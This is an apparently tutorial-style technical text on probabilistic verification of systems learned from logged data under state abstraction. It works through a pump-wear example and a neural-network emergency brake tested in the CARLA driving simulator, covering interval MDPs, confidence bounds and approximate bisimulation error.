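With three cells, 1,000 samples and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 2.3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. It falls to 0.04 with about 4,240 samples.

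Most of that increase is avoidable. The proof uses only the bound that each signed term lies between −2 and 2, an interval of length 4. But once the concrete state is fixed, the term's possible values span a length of at most 2. A standard, sharper form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses that length and recovers Weissman's formula exactly, with a failure probability of 0.04 for 1,000 samples. An engineer can therefore keep the old interval but has to restate what it contains.

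In the new bound, "error" means the distance between the learned row and

(1/N) · Σ P(Xᵢ, c′), summed over the N visits,

which is the average under the visitation weights of the data actually collected. Starre points out that this target is not fixed in advance. It moves with every new sample, and no single set of weights serves as the truth. The bound holds even if the operators change their policy halfway through, because the target changes too.

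In the four-state chain, the interval's coverage depends on the choice of target. Half of the visits to A lead to B in the long run, but the outcomes come in runs because a visit that leads to B makes another B more likely. With a large log, the usual 95% interval for a proportion contains the long-run value of 0.5 only about 89% of the time, but it contains the average probability of moving to B over the visits actually made about 95% of the time. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the runs would be longer, and the interval would contain the long-run value only about half the time and the average over the actual visits almost always.

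Dependence can also make an interval wider than necessary. In the original pump log, failures are more evenly spaced than heads in a series of independent coin tosses, because every new pump has to wear out before it fails. The number of failures in 15,000 running steps has a standard deviation of about 22, compared with about 31 if the steps were independent.

For the pump, the interval from 0.063 to 0.071 is valid for the average failure probability over the 15,000 logged steps. But the verification program applies it to every future step and every concrete state in the cell, which the theorem does not justify.

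Starre and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities of states in the same cell differ by at most a known amount, which lets them go from the cell's average to its individual states. The assumption also lets them bound the value lost through abstraction, which a later section covers. For the pump, the amount would be 0.2, but the operators can't get this number from their log of cells.

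### The pump under a different replacement policy

Suppose that during data collection the staff replaced every pump with a fresh one after five running steps, or earlier if it failed, and that swapping a working pump took no time. By the survival formula from the first section, F(n) = 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ, about 147 of 1,000 fresh pumps fail within five steps, and the 1,000 pumps run for about 4,829 steps in total. The learned failure rate is therefore 147/4,829, or about 0.030 per step. Only 15% of the running steps began with a worn pump, compared with a third when staff replaced pumps only after a failure.

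The operators now want to know whether a fresh pump could run for 20 steps without replacement. The learned model gives a survival probability of (1 − 0.030)²⁰ ≈ 0.54, but the true probability is F(20) = 0.23 for a fresh pump and 0.01 for one that is already worn.

The confidence interval does little to correct this error. With 15,000 running steps in the log, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.028 to 0.033. Using the upper end at every step lowers the predicted survival only to 0.51, which is still more than twice the true value. A hundred times as much data from the same policy would raise this supposed lower bound to 0.54, because the extra data would only give a more precise average for pumps in their first five steps of running, which is the wrong rate for this prediction.

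The failure probability of a surviving pump rises with its age:

| Step since installation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failing in that step | 0 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.094 |

The log covers only the first five of these columns. If the cells had recorded the pump's age, those for ages beyond five steps would have been empty, with intervals from 0 to 1. The bound would have been useless, but the engineer would have known that data were missing. Merging all the ages into "running" meant that data about younger pumps were used for older ones too.

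Data from the new policy would reduce the error but not eliminate it. If the staff let fresh pumps run for up to 20 steps during collection, the learned failure rate would be about 0.061 and the predicted survival 0.28, which is much closer to 0.23. Some error would remain because the model still applies one failure rate at every age.

### Using the model to choose a policy

The danger is greatest when the engineer uses the learned model to find a better policy. In the model learned under five-step replacement, every running pump fails with probability 0.030, so replacing a working pump has no benefit. If a replacement has any cost, the best policy in the model is to run every pump until it fails. Under that policy the true long-run failure rate is 1/15 per running step, more than twice the model's prediction. The failure rate in the log was low because of the replacement schedule, which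 the new policy drops.

This can happen whenever a policy is optimised over a mixed cell. A new policy can change how often the system visits each concrete state in the cell, but the learned transition probabilities still weight those states by how often they were visited in the training data. An optimiser picks the policy with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to favour policies that the old weights make look better than they are. A verifier that takes the worst case over the learned intervals does not correct this, because the intervals are built around the average under the old weights.

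Off-policy evaluation, a closely related problem in reinforcement learning, is estimating how well one policy would perform using data collected under another. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) analyses a merged model with the same kind of data-weighted transition probabilities. In their analysis, the model values a new policy correctly despite the old weights if the policy chooses its actions from the cell alone and all concrete states in a cell have the same value for each action when the system follows the policy afterwards.

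The reason is short. Suppose that the policy is fixed, that v(c′) is the probability of eventually reaching danger from any concrete state in cell c′, and that c is itself a safe cell. From a concrete state s in c, the probability is then

Σ P(s, c′) · v(c′), summed over the next cells c′.

If this sum is the same for every s in c, the weights do not affect the average of the sums. For a deadline, the probabilities must match for each number of remaining steps.

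This condition is weaker than bisimulation, because states with different transition probabilities can still have the same chance of danger. It is hard to check, because the engineer would need the concrete states' danger probabilities, which the model was supposed to provide. It also depends on the policy, so a partition that meets it for one policy can fail it for another. The pump fails it for 20 steps without replacement, because a fresh pump survives them with probability 0.23 and a worn pump with probability 0.01.

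Even when merged states share their values, the amount of data needed can be enormous. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that merge states that none of their candidate value functions distinguishes. The concentrability coefficient, a common measure of whether logged data suit a new policy, is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy reaches a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. A small coefficient means the data cover everything the new policy does often.

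Jia and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed depends on this coefficient in the merged model, not in the original system. In one of their examples, the coefficient grows no faster than the cube of the number of steps H in the original system, but exponentially with H in the merged model. Averaging the transitions can make the new policy reach some cells far more often in the model than it would in reality, and the data may contain almost no visits to those cells. Recording complete runs instead of separate transitions does not help in the worst case. An engineer can therefore have far too little data even after checking that the log covers the states the new policy will actually visit.

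### Optimism and abstraction error

A learner that keeps acting in the real system can collect new data whenever its policy changes. Many such learners explore by optimism: they assume that an action they have rarely tried is as good as the data allow. Starre and colleagues illustrated their result with R-MAX, an algorithm that initially gives every untried action the maximum reward. This leads the learner to try the action, and the assumption is dropped after a set number of samples. They used their martingale bound to prove that R-MAX still reaches near-optimal performance, minus a penalty for the differences within cells, when it observes only cells. The number of steps it needs depends on the number of cells, not the much larger number of concrete states.

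Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, gave a similar result for more recent algorithms. They measure regret, the total reward that the learner loses compared with an optimal policy. One of their bounds concerns UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. Over K episodes of H steps each, with X cells and A actions, its regret is at most of the order of

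ε · K + H · √(X · A · H · K),

up to logarithmic factors and once K is large enough. The quantity ε depends on the largest differences in reward and in transition probabilities between states in the same cell.

The second term is the loss from learning, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first term is the loss from the abstraction, which stays at about ε per episode however long the learner runs. Optimism thus limits the loss that the abstraction error causes in each episode, even if the learner doesn't know ε or the visitation weights, but it can't remove the error. Kandemir and Çelikok also proved that in the worst case every learner that acts through the cells incurs a loss of this kind.

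A learner can have low regret and still be very likely to fail from a rare concrete state, so low regret is not a safety bound. Optimism is also unsuitable for verification, which should assume that unknown transitions are as harmful as the data allow.

The learner could instead change its cells during learning. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) proposes an algorithm that splits or merges regions of the state space to reduce the estimated loss in performance. But splitting the right cell requires evidence that its members differ, and a learner that acts through a coarse partition may never collect it. Kandemir and Çelikok prove this for learners that score each candidate partition by how well it predicts its own cells. Such a learner can prefer a partition that merges states with different best actions, and the data it collects while using that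 partition cannot show that the merge is wrong.

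## Widening the intervals to cover every state in a cell

An engineer who has to keep a mixed cell can still get a valid bound from it, by giving the model a range of transition probabilities instead of an average. For cells c and c′ and an action a, the range runs from

min P(s, a, c′) to max P(s, a, c′), over all concrete states s in c.

If the extremes come from data, the engineer also widens the interval at both ends by a margin for sampling error. The result is still an interval MDP, so the program from the first section can solve it unchanged.

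The idea dates from 1997, although the online copy of the paper is dated 2013. In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, Dean, Givan and Leach (2013) wanted to shrink MDPs that had known transition probabilities but too many states to handle one by one. They merged states that behaved nearly alike, recorded the lowest and highest transition probabilities in each cell, and called the result a bounded-parameter MDP. These intervals cover the differences between states in a cell and no sampling error, whereas the intervals in the earlier sections cover only sampling error. Both kinds of model have the same form, so a reader has to find out how the engineer built an interval to know which errors it covers.

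The pump's failure probability per step is 0 when fresh and 0.2 when worn, so the failure interval runs from 0 to 0.2. The worst case is 0.2 at every step, which gives a guaranteed probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.33 of surviving five steps. This bound is exact for a worn pump and valid but very loose for a fresh one, whose true probability is 0.85. Over 20 steps the bound falls to 0.01, while a fresh pump's true probability is 0.23.

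The 0.2 has to come from outside the operators' log. Suppose the manufacturer runs 1,000 worn pumps for one step each and 200 of them fail. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for counts that contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, is about 0.176 to 0.226. With 0.226 as the worst case, guaranteed survival is 0.28. Further tests would move this figure towards 0.33 but no further, because the rest of the gap for a fresh pump comes from sharing a cell with worn pumps.

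The widened interval doesn't depend on the visitation weights, so it no longer matters how often the staff replaced pumps during data collection. But the model still can't help choose a replacement schedule, because the interval allows a new pump to have the same failure probability as a worn one.

### Why the bound holds

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) defines an abstraction as sound if, for every concrete state in a safe cell and every action, the model permits that state's own row of transition probabilities. Intervals that run from the minimum to the maximum transition probability over the cell's states meet this condition by construction.

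The bound then follows by induction on the number of steps. Let v(s, n) be the true probability of reaching danger within n steps from the concrete state s, under a controller that chooses its action from the cell. Let V(c, n) be the model's worst case after n rounds. The claim is that v(s, n) ≤ V(c, n) for every s in c. With no steps left, this follows from the cautious labelling rule, which marks a cell unsafe if any member is unsafe. If the claim holds for n steps and c is a safe cell, then

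v(s, n + 1) ≤ Σ P(s, c′) · V(c′, n) ≤ V(c, n + 1).

The left inequality holds because the true danger from each successor state is at most the worst case for its cell. The right one holds because nature picks the worst row it is allowed, and the row of s is one of the allowed rows.

Dean and colleagues add in a footnote that the original system is generally not a member of the family of MDPs that the intervals define, but that the bounds still apply to it. For example, no single failure probability between 0 and 0.2 reproduces a pump that starts fresh and wears out, but the recursion allows a different probability at each step, including 0 while the pump is fresh and 0.2 afterwards. Their method can also be used to choose actions, because a policy that is optimal in the pessimistic model achieves at least the computed lower bound in the original system. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues later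 published a short proof of the bounds for discounted rewards in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*. They had worked it out with Givan's help because the 1997 paper on bounded-parameter MDPs didn't contain it.

With estimated intervals, the confidence level now applies to a claim that makes sense for a mixed cell. The engineer can state that the transition probabilities of every concrete state lie inside the intervals of its cell, rather than that the true Markov decision process on these cells lies inside the intervals. The harder part is justifying that this holds for every state.

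### An emergency brake with a neural detector

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tried to justify it for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle ahead. At each step, if the network detects the obstacle, the controller brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on the time left before a collision and on a measure of how much room a human driver would have. If the network misses the obstacle, the controller doesn't brake. The car counts as safe if it stops more than 5 m from the obstacle.

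Standard methods can produce a cautious model of the car's motion and controller. The uncertain part is the probability of detection, which changes continuously with distance, while the model has a finite number of distance bins. Cleaveland and colleagues build that part in three steps.

They first divide the distances into bins of equal width or with equal numbers of data points. They then count the detections in each bin and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, dividing the error allowance equally among the bins. As they point out, this interval covers only the average detection probability in the bin.

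The last step is the enlargement. They fit one logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that gives detection probability as a function of distance, to the whole dataset. For each bin they take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values, and move both ends of the interval outwards by δ:

[lower end − δ, upper end + δ].

They add the full δ on each side because the average could lie anywhere between the extremes. If it equals the minimum, for example, the maximum is δ above it. This works for any visitation weights, since a weighted average always lies between the extremes. For the pump, the original log gives an interval of 0.063 to 0.071 and the known spread is 0.2, so the widened interval allows a failure probability of up to 0.271. Guaranteed survival is then 0.21, lower than the 0.33 obtained when the extremes are known directly.

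Narrower bins contain fewer data points, so their Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider, but those intervals need less enlargement. In a test with artificial perception, the detection probability at a distance of x metres was 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). Around 35 m, where this curve is steepest, δ is about 0.12 for a 5 m bin and 0.24 for a 10 m bin.

Their theorem states that, at the chosen confidence level, the true safety probability lies between the lowest and highest values computed from the combined model. It assumes that δ is at least as large as the true variation of the detection probability in every bin. In a footnote, they report that this assumption "has been largely upheld" in their case studies and leave its theoretical investigation to future work. The size of the abstraction error is therefore an assumption, and the evidence for it is a logistic curve fitted to data. With one variable,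 such a curve can only rise or only fall. If glare made the network miss the obstacle only between 40 and 42 m, the curve would smooth over this dip in detection probability and δ would be too small.

### The results in the driving simulator

For a more realistic test, Cleaveland and colleagues used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 perception data points from 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m away. To measure the true safety probability, they then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the safety probability was about 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38.

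They compared four ways of modelling detection, each with a range of bin widths.

| Model of detection in each bin | Did the computed range contain the true safety probability? |
|---|---|
| Average only, with no interval | Never |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, not enlarged | Only with small bins |
| Confidence interval of the logistic curve | Not with small bins |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, enlarged by δ | With every bin width |

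The second row matches the theory. In a small bin the detection probability hardly varies, so an interval for the average nearly covers the extremes too. The third row shows the danger of trusting the fitted curve. With artificial perception, where the true detection probability was logistic, the curve's own confidence intervals gave almost perfect results. In CARLA they failed with small bins because the real detector didn't follow a logistic curve. The enlargement depends on the same curve, but only on how much it changes within each bin.

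The success in the last row is limited evidence. Every bin width used the same 181,000 data points and the same 500 test runs, so the row is effectively one test under several settings, from one starting distance and speed. The enlarged ranges were also quite wide when the bins were large, so they were more likely to contain the answer. In the artificial case, 70% of the enlargement was enough.

The sampling margin may also be too narrow, because a Clopper–Pearson interval requires independent trials. The 181,000 data points come from 500 runs, so each run supplies about 362 frames, or one for every 0.6 m of road. In a 5 m bin, each run contributes eight or nine nearly identical pictures of the same car. If the detector gave the same answer for all the frames from a run, the roughly 4,300 frames in that bin would carry only as much information as 500 independent ones, and the interval would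 have to be about three times as wide. Cleaveland and colleagues do not discuss whether the frames are independent. Bins narrower than 0.6 m largely avoid the problem, because each run then contributes at most about one frame to a bin.

Dependence between frames would have a further consequence. If distance alone fixed the detection probability, with fresh randomness in every frame, the results at given distances would be independent. Dependence therefore means that something else, such as lighting or the angle of view, also affects detection. The variation in a bin would then include the effect of that other factor, and a curve that depends only on distance can't measure it. (Errors that persist over time also make the whole drive more dangerous than the model allows, and a later section deals with them.)

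### Where a bound on the variation can come from

Other methods replace the fitted curve with an assumption about the system's physics. The weakest assumption that still gives a proof is probably that the system has a known Lipschitz constant L. This means that two copies of the system that receive the same input and disturbance end a step at most L times as far apart as they began it.

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, show how to build intervals from such a constant without knowing the equations of motion. Each logged step has a starting state x, an input and a next state x⁺. Let r be the distance from x to the farthest point of its cell. Had the system started anywhere else in the cell, the same disturbance would have taken it to within L · r of x⁺. They therefore draw a region of that radius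 around x⁺ and compare it with each possible next cell c′:

- If the region lies entirely inside c′, every state in the starting cell would have moved to c′. The step counts towards the lower end of the interval.
- If the region merely touches c′, some state might have moved there. The step counts only towards the upper end.

A Clopper–Pearson calculation on the two counts then adds a margin for sampling error. The method tests each disturbance against the whole cell, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate an average and correct it afterwards. The disturbances must be independent and come from one distribution.

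The method needs a lot of data. In a car-parking problem with only two position coordinates, Nazeri and colleagues used 200 million samples and about 72 minutes to build a model with 144 cells and 8,199 transitions. With one region per cell, the guarantee was vacuous because the lower ends of the intervals were all 0. Two cars that receive the same command and the same disturbance stay the same distance apart, so L is 1 and the region around x⁺ is always too wide to fit inside a cell. The researchers therefore divided each cell into nine parts, computed intervals for each part, and gave the cell the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. This requires a large total because the samples are split among all combinations of part and control input, leaving about 1,300 for each.

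Nazeri and colleagues note that an engineer can compute the constant when the dynamics are known and can otherwise estimate it from data under additional smoothness assumptions. An estimate that is too low makes the intervals too narrow, and the stated confidence doesn't account for that. Some systems have no such constant. For example, a ball that just clears the edge of a table and one that just clips it can start a step very close together and end it far apart.

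An engineer who knows the equations of motion needs only to record samples of the noise and calculate where each one would send the whole cell. Bahmani and colleagues describe one such method, by Badings and colleagues, which assumes known linear dynamics and additive noise of unknown distribution. Nazeri and colleagues object to methods that need separate noise samples when the dynamics are unknown, because a log of a real machine shows only the combined effect of the dynamics and the noise.

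Another method is Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth function to noisy data and estimates the error at every point. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) uses it to learn an unknown function f that gives the next state. The motion is deterministic, and only the measurements are noisy. The intervals cover both the regression error and the size of the cells, and the verifier sorts starting states into those that certainly, possibly or never satisfy the requirement.

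Their proof assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that f belongs to a family of functions fixed by a chosen kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. It also assumes a known upper limit on f's norm in that family, which roughly measures how wiggly f is. They argue that the family isn't overly restrictive, because with common kernels it contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous one. But close approximations to a function with a sharp bend may all have very large norms, so the limit on the norm restricts f more than the choice of family does. If an engineer sets that limit too low, the intervals will be too narrow.

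All these methods assume that the recorded state is the full concrete state. A Lipschitz constant for a drone's position and velocity limits how much the drone's behavior can differ across the positions and velocities in a cell, but not how much it can differ between a sound rotor and a cracked one. The methods also wouldn't help the pump operators, who don't measure wear.

The choice of method can also affect which requirements are easy to check, because some methods produce intervals that start at 0. Suppose the staff must eventually replace every pump. Since they replace pumps that fail, the real system meets this requirement with probability 1. In the widened model, the failure probability can be 0 at every step, so the guaranteed probability of replacement is 0. If the interval started at 0.001, the guaranteed probability would be 1. Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if the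 interval for every possible transition starts above 0. They show that the usual tools for checking rich temporal requirements on MDPs also work on stable models, but that other models need a more demanding, game-like analysis. The method with known linear dynamics gives stable models, whereas the one from Nazeri and colleagues can give unstable ones.

### Behaviours that the real system cannot produce

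Even when every interval is as narrow as the cell permits, an interval MDP can allow combinations of probabilities that no concrete state has. Gracia and Lahijanian call these combinations spurious and illustrate them with a small linear system. They divide its disturbance into five equally likely pieces. From a given cell, piece 1 takes the system to region 1 or 2, piece 2 to region 2 or 3, and so on up to piece 5, which takes it to region 5 or 6. The exact starting state and disturbance determine which of the two regions it reaches.

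An interval MDP records only separate probability limits for each region. Only one piece can lead to region 1, so its probability is at most 0.2. Two pieces can lead to region 2 and two to region 3, so each has a probability of at most 0.4. Nature can choose all three maxima at once because they add up to 1. If regions 1 to 3 were dangerous, the model would allow a probability of 1 of reaching danger, although the true probability is at most 0.6 because only pieces 1 to 3 can lead there.

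Gracia and Lahijanian compare several remedies. A multi-interval MDP also records limits for groups of regions, such as "regions 5 and 6 together have a probability of at least 0.2". A set-valued MDP instead keeps the pieces of the disturbance: each has its fixed probability of 0.2, and nature chooses only among the regions that the piece can reach. Applied to the question about regions 1 to 3, the models give these worst cases:

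| Model | Highest permitted probability of regions 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Interval MDP | 1 |
| Multi-interval MDP with the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | 0.8 |
| Multi-interval MDP with all five neighbouring pairs | 0.8 |
| Set-valued MDP | 0.6 |

They prove that, for the same division of states and disturbances, the set-valued model is always at least as tight as a multi-interval model, whichever groups the engineer chooses. It also avoids the linear programs that multi-interval models require, although it uses more memory than a plain interval MDP. The construction requires the distribution of the disturbance and a way to compute where each piece of the disturbance can take the cell, so an engineer who has only a log can't apply it directly.

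### Averages, intervals and games

A stochastic game removes spurious combinations differently, by making the opponent pick a concrete state from the cell. The next step then follows that state's complete row of probabilities.

Suppose a cell contains two states. The first moves to an unsafe cell with probability 0.1, and the second moves to a warning cell with probability 0.3. Otherwise, both stay safe forever. Half of all visits to the warning cell lead to the unsafe cell, so the true probability of reaching the unsafe cell is 0.1 from the first state and 0.15 from the second. The game therefore gives 0.15. The intervals allow a probability of 0.1 for the unsafe cell together with 0.2 for the warning cell, which gives 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, more than the true probability for either state.

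In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) compared games and intervals with plain averages on the same partitions. They proved that the range from an interval MDP or a game always contains the true value, while the value from an averaged model can be too high or too low. In their counterexample, the best achievable probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Merging two of the states and averaging gives 0.5, and merging a third state with them gives 1. A reader can't tell from either averaged model which way it errs or by how much. Their averages weight all concrete states equally, whereas a learned model weights them by how often they were visited. The states in a log can be visited equally often, so the counterexample applies to learned models too.

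In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments on standard benchmarks, games mostly gave narrower ranges than intervals did, often of zero width. Policies from averaged models were often close to optimal, which may explain why averages remain popular, but they could be arbitrarily bad. A valid range didn't guarantee a good policy either. With the most detailed type of partition and the game model, the ranges were narrow on 10 of 14 benchmarks, but the policies were good on only 5. Constructing the partitions also required analysing the full MDP, so the experiments compared ways of summarising a known model, not of learning an unknown one.

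Games have a further drawback when sensors are poor. In this construction, the agent chooses its action after the opponent has picked the concrete state. For the pump, the game's result can therefore rely on a policy of servicing worn pumps and running fresh ones, which staff can't follow without a wear sensor. They need a model in which the action depends only on the cell, as in the interval MDP.

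### When splitting a cell makes the model worse

Shrinking the cells removes all of these problems in the limit, since a cell with one concrete state has no variation, but a single split can make them worse. Tagorti and colleagues proved this after expecting to prove that refinement always helps.

Their example for averaged models uses rewards, but it works equally well with probabilities. Suppose a deterministic system has 1,000 states. State 1 leads straight to failure, each of states 2 to 10 leads to the next state, and states 11 to 1,000 lead straight to the goal. The true probability of success is therefore 0 from state 1 and 1 from every other state.

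If all 1,000 states share one cell and count equally, 990 of them lead to the goal and one leads to failure, so the averaged model gives a success probability of 990/991, or about 0.999. This is almost right for every state except the first. If states 1 to 10 are split off into a separate cell, one of them leads to failure, one leads to the other cell and eight stay in the cell, so the model gives all ten a success probability of 0.5. The average error over all the states rises from 0.002 to 0.005, and nine states whose values were nearly correct are now off by 0.5.

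Before the split, the bad state was hidden among 990 good ones in the large cell. The split left it in a cell with nine of them. If an engineer refines an averaged model and the answer changes from 0.999 to 0.5, the engineer can't tell from the change which figure is closer to the truth for a given state.

Widened intervals remain valid after any split, but they can become looser. In another of their examples, three states each have a probability of 0.7 of staying within the group and 0.3 of leaving it. Treated as one cell, they give the exact expected time before leaving, 1/0.3 = 3.33 steps. Splitting off state 3 widens the range for states 1 and 2 to between 2.89 and 3.89 steps, and splitting off state 1 or state 2 instead also loosens the bounds. The single cell fixed the probability of staying at exactly 0.7, but the split model has separate intervals for moving to each part and for each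 exit, which together allow the pair's total probability of leaving the group to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35.

Tagorti and colleagues proved that a split can't loosen the bounds if the old intervals already permitted every system that the new ones permit. This condition always holds for systems without randomness. For other systems, the engineer can enforce it by keeping the old cell's limits as a constraint on the total probability of its parts. Here, the two parts together must receive exactly 0.7. Such constraints are the group limits of a multi-interval MDP, so an engineer who refines step by step already has useful groups to record.

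## Combining approximate bisimulation with sampling error

An engineer may prefer an ordinary Markov model, with one number for each transition, to an interval model, and separately state how far the model's answers can be from the truth. This error bound combines a bisimulation guarantee with a statistical one. The bisimulation guarantee limits the distance between the system and the model for every concrete state in its scope, and it depends only on the system and the cells, not on the data. The statistical guarantee limits the distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates with a stated probability over the data, so an unlucky dataset can make it false.

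### Approximate bisimulation

Exact bisimulation requires all states in a cell to have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each cell. Approximate bisimulation keeps the condition on labels but lets the probabilities differ by up to ε. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) give a form of the condition that applies directly to a partition. For any two states s and t in the same cell, and for every set J of cells,

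|P(s, J) − P(t, J)| ≤ ε,

where P(s, J) is the total probability of moving from s into any cell in J. The largest such difference over all sets J is the total variation distance between the two rows of probabilities, and it equals half their L1 distance.

The condition covers sets of cells because small differences add up. Suppose s moves to each of four cells with probability 0.25, while t moves to two of them with probability 0.26 each and to the other two with probability 0.24 each. The probabilities for any single cell differ by only 0.01, but the probabilities of moving to either of the first two cells differ by 0.02. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) defines ε over sets of cells and then simplifies the formula to single cells, which gives too small an ε in cases like this one.

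To build the model, the engineer picks one representative state from each cell and gives the cell that state's transition probabilities. Zacchia Lun and colleagues reduce the error by also allowing transition probabilities that belong to no concrete state. In the pump example, choosing either a fresh or a worn pump as the representative leaves an error of 0.2 for the other. Using a hypothetical pump that fails with probability 0.1 leaves an error of 0.1 for each.

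Comparing each state only with its nearest neighbours can miss large differences within a cell. Suppose a pump has 101 levels of wear, numbered from 0 to 100, and fails with probability i/100 per step at level i. Neighbouring levels differ in failure probability by 0.01, but levels 0 and 100 differ by 1, and a clustering program that keeps joining neighbours could put all the levels in one cell. Bian and Abate found the same flaw in a weaker definition of approximate bisimulation from the literature. In their counterexample, two states satisfy the weaker definition for an arbitrarily small ε, yet one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other cannot.

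### Growth of the error with the horizon

A one-step difference of ε can accumulate over a longer run. Bian and Abate proved that if two states are ε-bisimilar, then for any event that depends only on the labels seen over the next k steps, their probabilities differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

which is never more than kε.

To see why, we can run one copy of the system from each state and coordinate their random moves so that, at each step, related copies move to related states with probability at least 1 − ε. The copies then stay related for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Related copies show the same labels, so the event can happen in one copy and not in the other only if they have stopped being related.

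Fresh and worn pumps are 0.2-bisimilar. The table compares the bound with the true difference between their survival probabilities, which is 2 × (0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ).

| Steps | Bound | True difference in survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The true difference peaks at 0.54 after six steps and then shrinks, because both kinds of pump eventually fail. The bound keeps rising towards 1, although no event in the log differs in probability by more than 0.54 between the two kinds at any horizon. The bound can't be improved without more information than ε and k. Bian and Abate show this with a pair of states, one that never leads to a target and one that leads there with probability ε per step. Their probabilities of reaching the target within k steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The pump would match this example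 if fresh pumps never wore out.

The bound is much more useful when ε is small. In the five-state chain from the section on choosing states, raising one failure probability from 0.1 to 0.1001 meant the merges were no longer exact bisimulations. They are still approximate bisimulations with ε = 0.0001, so over five steps they cause an error of at most 0.0005.

Bian and Abate tested their theorem on a weather model whose state is the humidity and whether it is raining. They divided humidity into 1,000 intervals, which gave ε = 0.001, and calculated the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three days. The merged model gave 0.3654, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.003. The exact answer, which they could calculate for this model, was 0.3658, so the actual error was about a seventh of the bound.

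Maintaining this accuracy over longer horizons requires many more cells. For systems whose transition probabilities vary smoothly, Bian and Abate show that the permitted diameter of a cell is proportional to ε. Keeping the same total error over ten times as many steps requires an ε about ten times smaller, and therefore cells ten times narrower. For a drone with six coordinates, that means a million times as many cells.

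### Bisimulation metrics

A single ε describes the worst pair of states in the whole partition. A bisimulation metric instead gives every pair its own distance, which is 0 exactly when the two states are bisimilar. In the version based on labels, d(s, t) is 1 if the labels differ, and otherwise

d(s, t) = γ · W(P(s, ·), P(t, ·)).

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance between the two next states when their random moves are coordinated to make that average as small as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight. The definition of d is circular because W depends on d, but for γ below 1 exactly one set of distances satisfies it.

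The equation for the pump is short. From a worn pump and a fresh one, the best coordination leads with probability 0.2 to a failed pump and a running one, which are at distance 1. With probability 0.1 both pumps are worn, at distance 0. With the remaining probability of 0.7, one is fresh and the other is worn, as before. For γ = 0.99 this gives

d = 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.7d),

so d is about 0.64.

A discounted failure probability can understate the risk in a safety argument because it gives a failure at step t a weight of only γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 has a weight of 0.37. Dividing the discounted probability by γⁿ gives an upper bound on the ordinary probability of a failure within n steps. For 100 steps, this multiplies the discounted probability by 2.7.

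### An error budget

Suppose that the rows of any two states in the same cell are within a total variation distance w of each other. The estimated row for a cell approaches an average of its states' rows, and this average is within w of each of them. Suppose also that, with 95% confidence for all cells together, each estimated row is within e of this average. The row of every concrete state is then within w + e of the learned row, so over k steps the model's error is at most

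1 − (1 − w − e)ᵏ ≤ k · (w + e).

The 95% applies only to e. The value of w has to come from a proof or from an assumption about the system.

With w = 0.001 and e = 0.001, the error over 100 steps is at most 0.2, or 0.18 by the exact formula. Unlimited data would remove e but still leave a bound of 0.1. If the requirement allows a failure probability of 0.05, no amount of data is enough to prove with this bound that the system meets it, even if the model gives a failure probability of 0.

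By Weissman's inequality, reducing e to 0.001 in a model with ten cells requires about 6.1 million visits to each cell for 95% confidence in all ten rows.

Narrower cells reduce w but leave less data for each cell. If the state has one coordinate, halving the cell width halves w. It also halves the number of visits per cell and doubles the number of cells that each cell can lead to, so e roughly doubles. For a fixed amount of data, the total is therefore smallest when w and e are about equal. By the same reasoning, with six coordinates the total is smallest when w is about six times e, so most of the total is abstraction error even at the best cell width.

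In the pump log, a worn pump's row is 0.133 away from the learned one, and the 95% interval adds 0.004 for sampling error. Over five steps the error bound is 0.52, and unlimited data would lower it only to 0.51. Since the model predicts a survival probability of 0.71, the engineer can guarantee 0.19 with the existing log and 0.20 with unlimited data.

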